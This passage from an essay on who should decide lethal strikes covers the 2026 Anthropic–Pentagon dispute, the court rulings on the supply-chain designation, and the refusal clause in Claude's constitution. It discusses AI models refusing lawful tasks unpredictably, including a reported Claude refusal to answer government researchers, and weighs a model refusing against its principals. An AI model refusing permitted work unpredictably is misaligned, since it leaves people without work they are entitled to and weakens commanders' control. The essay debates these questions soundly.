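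Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 26 February he said publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

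His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about errors, so a more reliable model would weaken it, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky object even to weapons that obey the law perfectly. But Anthropic's restriction would still have left decisions about killing to people, at least where the Pentagon used Claude. It would have left the sergeant free to decide for herself about the water carrier.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon denied wanting autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

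In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from certain defence contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in an internal memorandum that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

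An approval role of that kind would have required a commander to get a civilian's approval by telephone before a strike. But in her order, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. The limits were purely contractual. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the questions soldiers asked it, change the model or shut it down.

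### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. Her ruling protects a company that publicly refuses to sell its product for some uses, but she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

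The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this way when it trains it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company has "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

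Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had given this refusal little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

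Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought this law also required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The designation the appeals court upheld remains in force, while Lin has permanently blocked the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

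On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

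If the September ruling stands, a developer that, against the Pentagon's wishes, trains a model to decline lawful strikes could lose its defence business for that alone. It could still build such a model for an army that asked for one, and the choice would then be the army's.

Even people who admire mercy have some reason to share Katsas's worry. When the sergeant declines to fire, one strike doesn't happen, and her commander can ask her why or send someone else. If a model declines, every unit that uses it may get the same refusal at the same time. In tests, language models' refusals also depend heavily on how someone words a request, so commanders might not be able to predict when a model would refuse.

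### Claude as a soldier who refuses

Anthropic has also written a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. According to one passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, which quotes the passage, describes this treatment of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the document.

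The comparison is about refusing to commit a wrong, not about restraint beyond the law of war. Peaceful protesters are not lawful targets, so a soldier who refuses to shoot them is like one who refuses to kill a prisoner. An order to attack the water carrier is legitimate, and the passage gives Claude no reason to spare him. The constitution may not apply to the versions of Claude that soldiers use, since Anthropic limits it to its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

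Critics object that a company has no authority to set such limits for an army. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the President and the American people. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

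This is a good objection to a company that overrules commanders during a battle. Nobody elected Amodei, and a firm that could block a strike out of mercy could also block one to protect its sales in the enemy's country. The objection is weaker against a firm that states its terms before anyone signs a contract. A firm that declines to supply a product for some purpose leaves the government free to make its own decisions and buy elsewhere. But if one company has a model nobody else can match, buying elsewhere becomes harder, and the company's terms of service could then limit what the army can do.

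People who want stronger protections can also doubt whether a company should choose them. A comment from the University of Oxford notes that Anthropic did not clearly integrate many human rights into the constitution, including the right to liberty and freedom of religion. It finds this regrettable, especially because states have limited capacity or willingness to regulate systems like Claude.

### Dividing the discretion

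| Holder | Knowledge of the case | Consistency | Accountability | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Can see the person | Varies with character, mood and luck | Answers to superiors and courts martial, but mercy often leaves no record | Weak against orders and comrades |
| Commander | Knows the area and the campaign | Good, if subordinates pass the order on faithfully | Written orders that investigators can examine | Can withstand complaints, but a successor may change the order |
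| Government | Knows broad categories only | High while the policy lasts | Legislatures, courts and voters | Depends on who is in office |
| Developer | Knows the system's weaknesses, not the battlefield | High in contracts, doubtful in a model's refusals | Contracts and courts, but no voters | Anthropic held out, but the Pentagon could replace it |

An army has reason to limit how many people can refuse a strike once its troops are under fire. If all four had that power and each independently refused 5% of lawful strikes, a patrol calling for help would be turned down about 19% of the time. Real refusals would overlap, so fewer strikes would be refused than this suggests.

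It makes more sense to give each decision to whoever knows most about it. A developer knows when its system is too unreliable to be used to kill people, and it can refuse to sell the system for that purpose before anyone depends on it. A commander can set a rule protecting groups of people he has thought of in advance, such as families living among fighters, although the rule will sometimes protect an empty house. A government can require that a person take part in each decision to attack someone, and it can protect that person from punishment for declining to strike when nobody is in immediate danger.

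Only the soldier can respond to something about the particular man being targeted, so she should make the last decision about him. She is also the easiest of the four to overrule. At Kunduz, for example, the pilots could ask to warn the crowd but could not order a warning themselves, and they dropped the bombs.
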